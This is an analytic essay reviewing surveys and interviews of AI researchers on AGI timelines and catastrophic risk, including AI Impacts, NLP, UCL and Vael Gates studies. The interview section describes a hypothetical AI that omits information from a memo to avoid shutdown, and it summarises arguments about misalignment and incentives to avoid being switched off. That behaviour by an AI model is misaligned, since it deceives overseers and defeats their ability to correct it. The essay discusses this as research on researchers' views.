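The mean probability for extremely bad outcomes fell, but respondents also put less probability on extremely good outcomes, so the fall is hard to read as reassuring. Part of the change may come from the questionnaire, because AI Impacts altered the order and flow of the questions in 2023.

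None of this shows that researchers think dates and risk are unrelated. Respondents answer the outcome question on the assumption that HLMI will exist, so a change in the expected date should change their answers only if they think it affects how well things go. A researcher might think that 13 fewer years of preparation make disaster more likely, but she might also think that most of the useful safety work will happen in the last few years before HLMI anyway.

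Dates matter more directly for the risk by some deadline. Suppose a researcher gives a 5% chance of catastrophe if HLMI arrives this century, and raises the chance of its arriving this century from 70% to 80%. Ignoring other kinds of AI, her risk for the century rises from

0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5% to 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%.

This is a coherent response, but the surveys could not have detected it. Only 149 people answered the general extinction question in 2022, and their answers varied widely, so the change in the mean answer has a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points either way. The only extinction question with a deadline, "within the next 100 years", was new in 2023, so there are no earlier answers to compare.

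Between the waves, ChatGPT also came out, two open letters warned about AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Some researchers may have become more worried because AI seemed closer but less worried because governments were paying attention, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers as a group came to expect HLMI much sooner, but their average risk estimate did not jump. The comparison therefore rules out a large effect on the average. In Converse's terms, there is little sign of dynamic constraint between the two beliefs, at least over one year and across different samples. Following the same people would be a better test. In 2022 AI Impacts recontacted earlier respondents for that purpose, but the comparison between 2022 and 2023 does not track individuals.

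### Does each person's date predict their risk estimate?

A simpler check would be to see whether the people who expect HLMI soonest also give the highest risk estimates. The anonymised data are public and large enough for this. In 2023, 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents forecast HLMI and 2,704 answered the outcome question, so at least 1,640 did both.

Nobody seems to have published an analysis of how each respondent's timeline relates to their risk estimate. The main text of Grace and colleagues' paper does not include one. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the forecasts of dates, but it is about how to fit curves to people's answers and combine them.

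The closest published evidence is a comparison between groups. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents did, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that their median estimates of the probability of extinction or disempowerment were higher. This fits the idea that people who expect HLMI sooner worry more. But the groups differ in many other ways, and within each group, those who expect HLMI sooner might be no more worried than the rest, or even less worried.

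Respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave somewhat higher risk estimates than those who had thought about them less. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more.

### Russell's argument and the priority of safety

One set of questions tested Russell's argument directly. Respondents read a summary of it and then judged the problem it describes.

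In 2022, 58% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, 24% called it moderately important, and 18% said it was unimportant or not a real problem. Most (57%) thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but only 27% thought it was more valuable to work on today, and 40% thought it was less valuable. The 2023 answers were similar, with 54% calling the problem at least very important and 57% calling it harder.

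Since 82% thought the problem at least moderately important and 40% thought it less valuable to work on now, at least 22% must have held both views. They may think the problem is so hard that work on it will achieve little before the systems that cause it exist. But difficulty can also be a reason to start early, as in Russell's asteroid example, so these respondents need some reason to expect that later work will be soon enough.

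Respondents who called the problem important did not necessarily accept that AI could be catastrophic. The passage they read describes "highly undesirable" solutions but does not mention extinction, and someone could agree with it because of what recommendation algorithms already do. The answer scale is also weighted towards agreement, since three of its five options begin with "Yes".

Support for safety research is broader. In 2016, 49% of respondents wanted society to prioritise it more, and by 2023 the figure was 70%. The share who answered "much more" rose from 14% in 2016 to 33% in 2022. Baobao Zhang and colleagues found a similar total, 68%, in a separate 2019 survey of 524 authors at the same two conferences.

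In that 2019 survey, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was only 2%. Zhang and colleagues had reworded many questions, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with those of the other surveys. But about two thirds of researchers wanted more safety research whether their survey's median was 2% or 5%, so researchers evidently can want more of it without thinking a catastrophe is likely.

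The definition of safety research helps explain this. AI Impacts defines it as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems, and its examples include making algorithms easier to interpret and studying policies that would spread AI's benefits. A researcher who has never worried about extinction could easily want more of both kinds of research. In 2023, half of the respondents also saw an example about reducing bias in AI models, but adding it made no detectable difference to their answers.

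The answers are also relative to how much priority safety had at the time of each survey. AI safety received far more attention in 2023 than in 2016, so a researcher who answered "more" both times had probably raised her idea of how much would be enough.

### How wording changed the answers

The largest framing effect is the gap between the dates for HLMI and for "full automation of labor", the surveys' term for the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two dates should be close together, because if machines could do every task in surgery, from reading scans to making incisions, little would remain of the surgeon's occupation.

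In fact they were 75 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Grace and colleagues point out several differences between the questions that might explain the gap:

- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before forecasting full automation, people had to forecast four specific occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then name one they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about such hard cases may have pushed their dates back.
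- Some people may have pictured physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have answered when companies would *adopt* the machines, although both questions asked about feasibility.

A second framing effect comes from how the surveys ask for a forecast. Half of the respondents received probabilities and supplied dates, such as the number of years until HLMI has a 50% chance of existing. The other half received dates and supplied probabilities, such as the chance of HLMI within 20 years. Anyone with a settled forecast would give equivalent answers either way, but in 2023 the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

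The published date of 2047 combines the two. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fit a smooth curve F to them, so that F(t) is that person's chance of HLMI by year t. They then average the curves of all N people,

(F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N,

and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. The choice of method can't easily explain the shift between 2022 and 2023, however, because the two waves used the same wordings. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 37 years of the previous wave.

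These effects are a problem for the consistency argument, which starts from what a researcher already believes about AI's power. A researcher who would say 2047 when asked about tasks and 2116 when asked about occupations has no settled belief about that. She could accept that powerful AI would be dangerous and still avoid most of the pressure to act by thinking about occupations instead of tasks.

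The questions about risk had framing effects too. These are the 2023 results:

| Question | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

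Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the outcome in the third row can't be more probable than the one in the second. Yet its median is twice as high. When this first happened, in 2022, AI Impacts suggested that it might be noise or the *representativeness heuristic*, in which a specific story seems more likely than a general one because it matches the picture people already have in mind. Noise now looks like a poor explanation, because the 2023 samples were much larger and the gap between the two means is almost three times its standard error.

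No individual made that mistake, because nobody saw both of those questions. But everyone who got an extinction question also got the outcome question in the first row. The survey assigned the extinction questions at random, so the 1,321 people in the second row should also have averaged about 9% on the outcome question. On average, then, they gave extinction or disempowerment about 7 percentage points more than all extremely bad outcomes together, so at least some of them must have rated the narrower category as more likely.

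A few of them could defend this by arguing that AI short of HLMI is more dangerous than HLMI, or that permanent human disempowerment would not be extremely bad. I suspect the question format explains more of it, since people had to divide 100% among five results in the outcome question but not in the extinction question.

This would then be a mistake about two ways of stating a risk, and it would not be evidence about whether the same people's views on AI's impact and its dangers fit together.

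### Objections to the surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told *Scientific American* that many of the questions came from the perspective of people who fear AI will end humanity. He objected in particular to questions in which respondents must assume that HLMI will exist. Not every AI researcher accepts that assumption, and he thought almost any answers to these questions could support alarming conclusions. He would have preferred a careful analysis of specific risks to questions about how much to worry.

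He is right about the assumption in the outcome question. A researcher who thinks HLMI has a 1% chance of ever existing could still give a 20% probability that it would be extremely bad, and she would look far more worried than she is. But the three extinction questions don't ask respondents to assume HLMI, and their medians were no lower. His wish for a proper risk analysis is harder to answer, because a respondent who types "5%" gives no reason for it.

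A related worry is that the questionnaire primes people to think about extinction. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction, even as an example.

Critics have also pointed out that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on catastrophic risks from AI, paid for the research. Grace answers that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that she adjusted the results, especially since the questions and data are public. Funders can still influence which subjects get a large survey.

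Non-response is the more serious problem, because 85% of the people contacted in 2023 did not take part. Strictly speaking, we can infer very little about their views from the results. About 58% of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more, but they make up only about 9% of everyone contacted. If every non-respondent thought the risk was zero, the median for everyone contacted would be zero.

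Grace gives several reasons to think nothing like this happened. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so most people could not have declined because of the questions about risk. Of those who started answering, 95% reached the end, and they answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. Her best evidence is that the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about AI risk.

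Some bias remains. Dietterich stayed away because of his opinions, and when AI Impacts asked non-respondents in 2024 why they hadn't taken part, two of the twelve who answered gave similar reasons. Women were about a third less likely than average to respond, and they expected less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher risk estimates, so their underrepresentation lowers the overall estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also raises the possibility that surveys of AI researchers overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

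Even a perfect sample would leave some doubt about whether respondents who answered "5%" meant 5%. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. Grace doubts that her respondents made an error of that size. Someone who thought the risk was tiny but wanted to give a whole number would more naturally write 0% or 1%, and many respondents gave figures well above 5%.

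She concedes that nobody knows exactly which disasters the respondents had in mind. The extinction questions include "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and some respondents wrote that they were thinking of dangers other than extinction. In her experience, AI researchers often express more concern about those other dangers.

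## Two surveys that did not ask for a probability of catastrophe

Researchers who struggle to give a probability of catastrophe may still be able to say whether they find one plausible, or what worries them most. A team of language researchers asked the first question in 2022, and social scientists at University College London (UCL) asked the second in 2024. The answers are just as easy to misread as probability estimates.

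### Language researchers in 2022

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues report a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They ran it in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. The survey targeted people who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body. By their count, 6,323 people qualified, and 327 of them (about 5%) took part.

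The sample was lopsided. More than a third of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. About 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of the association's members, and 3% lived in China, compared with 9% of members. Nearly three quarters worked in academia.

Respondents read statements and chose between "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" and "disagree". There was no neutral option, and people who leaned only slightly one way were instructed to pick the matching "weakly" answer. They could also decline to answer, for example by calling the question ill-posed. The published percentages leave out those who declined and combine weak with full agreement, so some of the people counted as agreeing barely leaned that way.

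Two of the statements come close to the subject of transformative AI and its dangers:

- 73% agreed that labour automation from AI could plausibly bring changes this century on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution.
- 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

Michael and colleagues report that answers to the two statements were positively correlated, but their table of coefficients omits this pair because it covers only pairs from different parts of the questionnaire. At most 36% of respondents can have accepted both statements, so at least 37% accepted the transformation but not the catastrophe. If the answers had been unrelated, about 26% (0.73 × 0.36) would have accepted both, and a positive correlation should put the true overlap above that. So roughly 37% to 47% of respondents found a transformation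 plausible but not a catastrophe, which is at least half of those who found a transformation plausible. These figures are approximate because each percentage excludes people who didn't take a side on that statement.

### Why accepting only the first statement is consistent

The first statement is about machines taking over work, and the second is about decisions machines make. Many narrow systems that keep accounts and drive lorries could transform an economy without anyone giving them control of a weapon.

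A researcher might also think that both outcomes would come from the same powerful AI but give them very different probabilities. Suppose she gives a 60% chance to a transformation and, if it happens, a 3% chance to a catastrophe. She then gives a 1.8% chance to a catastrophe by that route, so she can reasonably call a transformation plausible and a catastrophe implausible.

Someone else with the same numbers might call both plausible. In the final version, published under the same title, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) warned that readers could take "plausible" to mean either possible or likely. Two researchers who both put the risk at 5%, the usual median in the AI Impacts surveys, could therefore have given opposite answers.

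Respondents had other complaints about the second statement. Some found "all-out nuclear war" far too strong and said they would have agreed with something milder. Some thought AI systems don't make decisions at all, since people choose the training data and where to use the result. One group thought it ridiculous that AI could start a nuclear war, because nobody would hand it the "big red button", while others thought that in a tense standoff, a mistake by an AI system supplying one minor indicator could be enough to start one. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% underestimates how many researchers are seriously concerned about AI's negative impacts. That is probably right for concern in general, but 36% could easily be too high as an estimate of how many think such a catastrophe is *likely*, because some people will have agreed with the statement thinking it was only possible.

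The 73% figure is also uncertain. Michael and colleagues suspect that some people answered quickly and replaced a hard question about the Industrial Revolution with an easier one, such as whether AI will make things "very weird and different pretty soon". Muehlhauser had noticed a similar mistake with the term "transformative AI".

### Who found a catastrophe plausible

Researchers could agree with the catastrophe statement without being impressed by AI. Michael and colleagues used principal component analysis, which looks for sets of answers that vary together. One set included the beliefs that AGI matters and that recent work is a step towards it, and the belief in a possible transformation was among its strongest items. The belief in a possible catastrophe was in a different set, with the views that most NLP research is scientifically dubious, that most work on explaining models is on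 the wrong track, and that the field will not do good in future. Each set accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the data, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that some respondents feared AI because they distrusted the people and methods behind it.

Differences between groups of respondents fit this reading. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were more likely than average to agree with the catastrophe statement. Michael and colleagues suggest that the harm AI has already done to these groups may have made them more pessimistic about people's ability to manage dangerous technology.

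Someone who thinks AI is shoddy and that governments will use it anyway has good reason to fear a false alarm that starts a war, even if she accepts none of Russell's premises about machines that make better decisions than people. We therefore can't infer from the 36% how many researchers had accepted the consistency argument, and some of the 36% may have rejected its first premise.

Most respondents (87%) expected NLP research to have a good overall effect on the world. Of these optimists, 32% also found a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who did not expect a good effect. The optimists in Grace and colleagues' survey showed the same pattern.

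Altogether, 23% of respondents expected a good future effect and also found a catastrophe plausible. Michael and colleagues offer two explanations, "assuming that respondents are consistent". These people may have thought a catastrophe was plausible but not likely, or they may have thought the benefits were large enough to outweigh the danger. Both positions are coherent, but the second requires much stronger assumptions about a person's values, as Jones's calculations showed.

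### Guessing what colleagues think

After each group of statements, respondents guessed what share of the field would agree with each one, choosing from five ranges such as 20–40%. Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges. They wanted to find false beliefs about the field, such as a view that everyone thinks is popular but few people hold.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
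|---|---|---|
| AI could plausibly bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution | 73% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Understanding AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent work is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| NLP research will have a good overall effect in future | 87% | 71% |
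| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on other sciences | 82% | 53% |

On average, respondents guessed almost exactly how many colleagues found a catastrophe plausible, which gives little support to the idea that researchers were hiding a common fear from one another. But they underestimated how many thought AI could transform society, guessing a gap of 20 percentage points between the two beliefs when the real gap was 37. So it was probably more common than researchers realised to expect a transformation but dismiss a catastrophe.

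They did best on open controversies such as AGI. Their largest error was about scaling, which means improving models with more data and computing power. They expected almost half of the field to think scaling could solve practically everything, but only 17% did. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling did not reflect what most of the field thought. In 2023, they noted that opinions might have shifted since the survey, which preceded the release of GPT-4.

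But an average can be accurate even when the individual guesses are bad. If half of the respondents had guessed 10% for the catastrophe statement and the other half 64%, the average would still have been 37%. Individual guesses across the survey were often far off. People who were "completely confident" in their guesses missed by an average of 20.9 percentage points, the most of any group. Those who were "slightly confident" did best, missing by an average of 18.5 points.

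Most of the large errors were also towards the middle of the scale, which people pick as a safe answer when they have no idea. This could explain why the guess for transformation was too low. It's a poor explanation for the accurate guess about catastrophe, since people with no idea would have guessed closer to 50%.

Another problem with calling these guesses wrong is that respondents were guessing about everyone who qualified for the survey, but Michael and colleagues could compare the guesses only with the answers of the 5% who took part. If the other 95% were less excited about AI than this mostly American, Twitter-using sample, 57% might have been a good estimate of how many researchers in the whole field thought a transformation was possible.

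### The University College London survey

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues used a much larger sample in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site since 2020, and emailed 99,516 of them at random. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and they analysed 4,260 responses. The first results appeared in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), which called the survey the largest of AI researchers to date.

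The sample is large but may not be representative. The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the questionnaire, and the 4,260 people in the analysis are about 4.3% of those invited. The survey was in English, respondents were unpaid, and 77% of them worked at universities or research organisations. The answers are also over two years old. As Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* points out, the fieldwork came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

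Of the researchers, 54% said AI had more benefits than risks, 33% said the two were roughly equal and 9% said there were more risks. The British public was much less positive. In a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, 28% thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

Asking whether AI will bring more benefits or more risks doesn't measure how large either will be. A researcher who expects AI to save people some typing and slightly reduce their privacy would choose "more benefits", and so might one who expects cures for most diseases and a 5% chance of extinction. Luye Bao and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. Bao's team grouped people by how they perceived both risks and benefits. The largest group, about 41% of the scientists, saw high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.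 Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive about AI.

### How 3,718 worries became 51 categories

The UCL team also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered. The researchers first tried software that sorts texts into topics, but it didn't help much. One of them then sorted a tenth of the answers by hand into 65 categories. After discussing these, the team settled on 51 categories and assigned every answer up to three of them. Ananya Karanam, who did most of this work, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

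Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, which the team defined as the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, accounted for 3.4%, or about 126 people. This is the source of the widely quoted figure of 3%.

The low figure depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. Worries about advanced AI getting out of hand could fall into at least five categories:

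| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

For example, the team put "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under safety. The five shares add up to 12%, but one answer could count in several categories, so between 4% and 12% of people named at least one of these worries. O'Donovan and colleagues did give a combined share for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. Those four shares add up to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them, so the categories hardly overlapped. If the five categories in the table overlapped equally little, about 11% of researchers had a worry of this kind.

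That would put it level with malicious use, the most common single category. Those answers would still be a small minority, and not all of them were about catastrophes. Karanam writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

Some catastrophic risks also fall outside these categories. A researcher who most fears terrorists using AI to start a pandemic could have ended up under malicious use. But the team's example of malicious use comes from someone who says outright that rogue superintelligent AI is not the worry.

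### Top worries and probabilities

The 3% is compatible with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 38% to 51% of researchers gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance. A researcher can give such an outcome a 10% chance and still worry more about another risk.

A group of 100 researchers could all give a 5% chance to human extinction from AI and an 80% chance to AI-generated misinformation corrupting elections. With the same probabilities, none of them would name extinction as their top worry if they all worried more about what is likely, and all 100 would if they worried more about what is worst. If asked whether extinction is *plausible*, they could split in any proportion, depending on how likely each of them thinks something has to be before it counts as plausible.

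The UCL survey shows how much the question format matters. When respondents could tick any number of harms on a list, 77% ticked misinformation and 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent, according to Tech Brew. In the open question, only 8.8% mentioned misinformation and 4.0% mentioned privacy. The categories don't match exactly, but the shares were lower by factors of about 9 and 16. If the share reporting existential risk fell in the same way, 3.4% in the open question would correspond to between 30% and 55% on a list. This range is only an illustration, since the shares for rare disasters and everyday harms may not fall equally, but it shows that 3.4% is compatible with very widespread concern.

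Direct evidence also suggests that researchers who see a serious chance of catastrophe may rank it low. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern different scenarios deserved, false information again came well ahead of powerful AI with the wrong goals. So the two surveys look less contradictory when they measure similar things.

A researcher can coherently put the chance of extinction at 5% and worry more about fake news, unless she also believes that her worries should be in proportion to the expected harm. A 5% chance of everyone dying amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and it is hard to see how misinformation could do comparable harm. But the UCL question was about what worries people, and worry doesn't follow expected deaths. Many people worry more about a job interview next week than about a pandemic, without thinking that the interview matters more to the world. The ranking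 still provides information that a probability can't, because it suggests that extinction is not what comes to mind first for many of the researchers who would write "5%" in a questionnaire.

### Whether researchers see AI as a normal technology

O'Donovan and colleagues think their results show that researchers see AI much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, as a "normal technology" whose harms come mainly from how people use it. They say a few powerful voices dominate public debate with extreme promises and threats, and they present the 3% as a corrective to the focus of "AI safety" on speculative, long-term risks.

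They also criticize Grace and colleagues' survey. In their view, asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, and reveals very little about how diverse or uncertain their opinions are. Grace and colleagues make the more modest claim that knowing the technology puts researchers in a good position to make educated guesses. Their results do show diversity, since individual estimates varied widely.

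The open question has an advantage over the earlier surveys. It did not mention human extinction or ask researchers to assume that HLMI would exist, so its wording could not have prompted them to think of extinction. The answers are good evidence that most researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but not that they think it is unlikely, because O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask how likely it was.

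The other answers are also compatible with expecting AI to be a very abnormal technology. One respondent in the jobs category feared mass unemployment because "this is the first time that AI may replace white collar jobs entirely". That is a worry about transformative AI, though not about extinction. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The team did not define AGI or give a date, so some of the 51% may have been thinking of something modest or centuries away. Still, their answer is somewhat at odds with the claim that researchers see AI as a technology like any other.

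As the consistency argument predicts, people who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their top worry (about 5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't). People who didn't think AGI inevitable were much more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%). This is some constraint in Converse's sense, but about 95% of those who thought AGI inevitable had a different top worry.

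Of all respondents, 29% thought AI should be developed as quickly as possible and about 40% disagreed. Those who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely to favour speed, and more likely to see more benefits than risks. So few respondents named existential risk that those who did may not be the ones who wanted speed. The belief that AGI is inevitable may also explain part of the enthusiasm, because slowing down will seem pointless even to a researcher who fears AGI but thinks it is coming anyway.

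## Ninety-seven interviews with machine learning researchers in 2022

Questionnaires record what researchers believe but rarely why they believe it. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates (2022), a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, conducted 97 interviews with AI researchers over Zoom, presenting two arguments about dangerous AI and discussing their replies. The same people talked about whether AGI would come, whether it would be dangerous and whether they would work on the danger, so the interviews show more clearly than the surveys how views on impact relate to views on risk and to conduct.

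### How the interviews worked

According to *Interviews*, the project's web page, Gates randomly selected 92 of the interviewees from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and found the other five through outside recommendations. Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) explains that those five were mostly senior people whose opinions on safety Gates expected to be especially useful. Random selection decided only who was invited, and researchers could ignore the invitation. But the email did not mention risks from advanced AI, so researchers worried about those risks had no special reason to accept.

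The typical interviewee was a young male academic in the United States. Eighty-seven of the 97 were men, 57 worked in the United States and 38 were PhD students. The median age was about 30, estimated from graduation dates.

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates began by asking about the biggest benefits and risks of AI and what the world would look like in 50 years, which most people had not thought about. Gates then described GPT-3, the language model of the day, and said that money, talent and better hardware might take AI further, though progress might hit a limit. Next, Gates asked whether there would ever be AI with the cognitive capacities to replace all current human jobs, such as a "CEO AI" or a "scientist AI", and if so, when. The project called this AGI for short.

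Gates then asked two follow-up questions. For the one on the alignment problem, Gates imagined telling a CEO AI to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, and pointed out how hard it is to express such goals mathematically. Gates then asked the interviewee to assess the argument that very capable AI will optimise something other than what its designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

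In the example for instrumental incentives, the same AI needs human approval for its big plans, and the humans want a one-page memo. The AI notices that certain information would make them shut it down, so it leaves that information out. The interviewee judged the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being "shut off or limited in pursuing their goals", and that this too is dangerous.

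Each probe combines a claim about how AI would behave with a claim that the behaviour is dangerous. A person can accept the first claim without accepting the second, as an audience member at Gates's later talk did: "Yes, on the incentive, unsure of the danger."

These were also debates. Gates often argued back, so an answer could come after several minutes of persuasion.

Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang then labelled passages in the transcripts with tags such as "valid" or "misuse is a bigger problem", and Maheen Shermohammed did the quantitative analysis, according to the announcement of the *“AI Risk Discussions” website*. The team described the tagging as somewhat haphazard. Huang did not work blind, and Gates corrected some tags but did not check them all.

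The team counted anyone who called an argument valid at any point as accepting it. By that rule, 55 people accepted the alignment argument, but at least 18 of them also called it invalid at another point. Of the 55 who accepted the argument about instrumental incentives, at least 15 also called that argument invalid at another point.

### What the interviewees expected

Three quarters of the interviewees (73 people) said at some point that AGI would come, and 22% said only that it never would. *Interviews* gives the dates mentioned by the 73:

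| When AGI would come | Share of the 73 |
|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 32% |
| In 50 to 200 years | 40% |
| In more than 200 years | 18% |
| Very wide range | 28% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because several people gave more than one answer in the course of the conversation.

These dates look late compared with the AI Impacts survey of the same year, in which authors from the same two conferences gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060. Fewer than a quarter of all 97 interviewees mentioned a date within 50 years, even though Gates's definition of AGI is easier to meet than that of HLMI, which also has to be cheaper than human workers. The two results could still be compatible, because a date mentioned in conversation may not be the date by which the speaker sees a 50% chance.

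The dates also reflect views in early 2022, before the language models PaLM and Gato came out that spring. None of the dozen or so interviewees in natural language processing expected AGI within 50 years. Gates thought the PaLM and Gato results already made AGI look closer.

Of the interviewees who responded to each argument, 58% accepted the alignment argument and 60% accepted the one about instrumental incentives. Among the 68 interviewees in academia who responded to both, 44% accepted both.

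### The objections in the interviewees' terms

People who said AGI would never come most often said they couldn't see it happening based on current progress. Others, according to Gates, thought that AI would need a body, or scientists would first have to understand the brain completely. Some saw something special in human biology or creativity, and some found it strange that people could make anything smarter than themselves.

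Another reason interviewees gave for not expecting AGI was that people would see the danger on the way there and stop. Someone who says this accepts that AGI would be dangerous and expects society to act on that. If the only survey question were whether AGI will come, this person would give the same answer as colleagues who think the idea is science fiction.

The objections to the alignment argument were these:

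- Researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI. This was the most common type of reply, though the tag covered a mixture of ideas.
- Humans have alignment problems too, so AI's would be no worse than what people already live with.
- Developers would test systems and catch problems before releasing them.
- Developers would not give a system an objective that caused the problem.
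- Alignment does not have to be perfect.

The researchers mostly answered the argument about instrumental incentives by saying that nobody would design the objective that way, or that humans or other AI systems would monitor the system. Some said people could physically stop the machine. Others thought nobody could predict how future systems would fail until those systems were closer to being built, an objection Gates had some sympathy with.

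Another 17 people thought that misuse was a bigger problem than misalignment. Eleven said other large-scale risks were worse than AGI. Russia invaded Ukraine while the interviews were going on, and Gates thought the invasion had influenced them.

Several of these objections are versions of the engineering reply to Russell's argument. They are also mostly forecasts about other people, namely that developers will test, choose sensible objectives and keep watch. An interviewee who expects AGI and relies on one of these forecasts is consistent, but relying on it gives her a reason to care about safety work, since she is calm only because she assumes somebody will do it. Many interviewees did seem to believe that companies or governments were handling the problem, or would be by the time it mattered.

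### Expecting AGI and accepting the arguments

Did the people who expected AGI also accept the arguments? The team published how many people gave each answer, along with a correlation of 0.282 between expecting AGI and accepting the alignment argument among the 92 people with a clear answer on both. Only one set of whole numbers fits those figures:

| | Accepted the alignment argument | Never accepted it | Total |
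|---|---|---|---|
| Said AGI would come | 46 | 26 | 72 |
| Said only that it never would | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 52 | 40 | 92 |

Of the 52 people who accepted the argument, 46 (88%) expected AGI, but only 46 (64%) of the 72 people who expected AGI accepted the argument. *Interviews* calls this asymmetry one of the main findings, and the team suggested that expecting AGI is almost a prerequisite for accepting the argument.

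The asymmetry is less informative than it looks. Of the 92 people, 78% expected AGI and 57% accepted the argument. So learning that someone accepted the argument raises the chance that they expected AGI from 78% to 88%, and learning that they expected AGI raises the chance that they accepted the argument from 57% to 64%. Both are increases by a factor of 1.13. They have to be equal, since for any two beliefs A and B,

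P(A given B) / P(A) = P(B given A) / P(B).

The two percentages differ only because more people expected AGI than accepted the argument. The same would happen with any common belief and a less common one associated with it.

In the table, 64% of the people who expected AGI accepted the argument, compared with 30% of those who didn't expect it. Only 20 people were in the second group, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 11 to 57 percentage points, but it is probably real. The same comparison for instrumental incentives gives 49 of 72 people who expected AGI (68%) and 6 of 17 who didn't (35%).

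Of the 20 people who said AGI would never come, 6 still accepted the alignment argument, so expecting AGI is not a strict prerequisite for accepting it. The two views are consistent because the argument is about what highly intelligent systems would do if someone built them, not whether anyone will.

The 26 people who expected AGI but never accepted the alignment argument can also be consistent, because the objections above are to later steps of Russell's argument.

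So there is some constraint between the two beliefs in Converse's sense, and more than in the surveys. It may come from reasoning, since people who have decided that AGI is impossible have little cause to think hard about what it would do. But it may also come from the interviews. An agreeable person will tend to say yes to both claims when a friendly interviewer argues for them, and counting anyone who *ever* agreed increases the effect of this tendency on the results.

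Researchers who expected AGI sooner were not consistently more likely to accept the arguments that AI is dangerous, as they might have been if expecting powerful AI led people to accept the danger. People who expected AGI within 50 years and people who put it more than 200 years away were both more likely to accept the alignment argument than people in between. For the instrumental incentives argument, the people in between were, if anything, the most likely to agree. The groups are small, and the team warned against drawing strong conclusions from either pattern.

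### An interviewee who completely agreed

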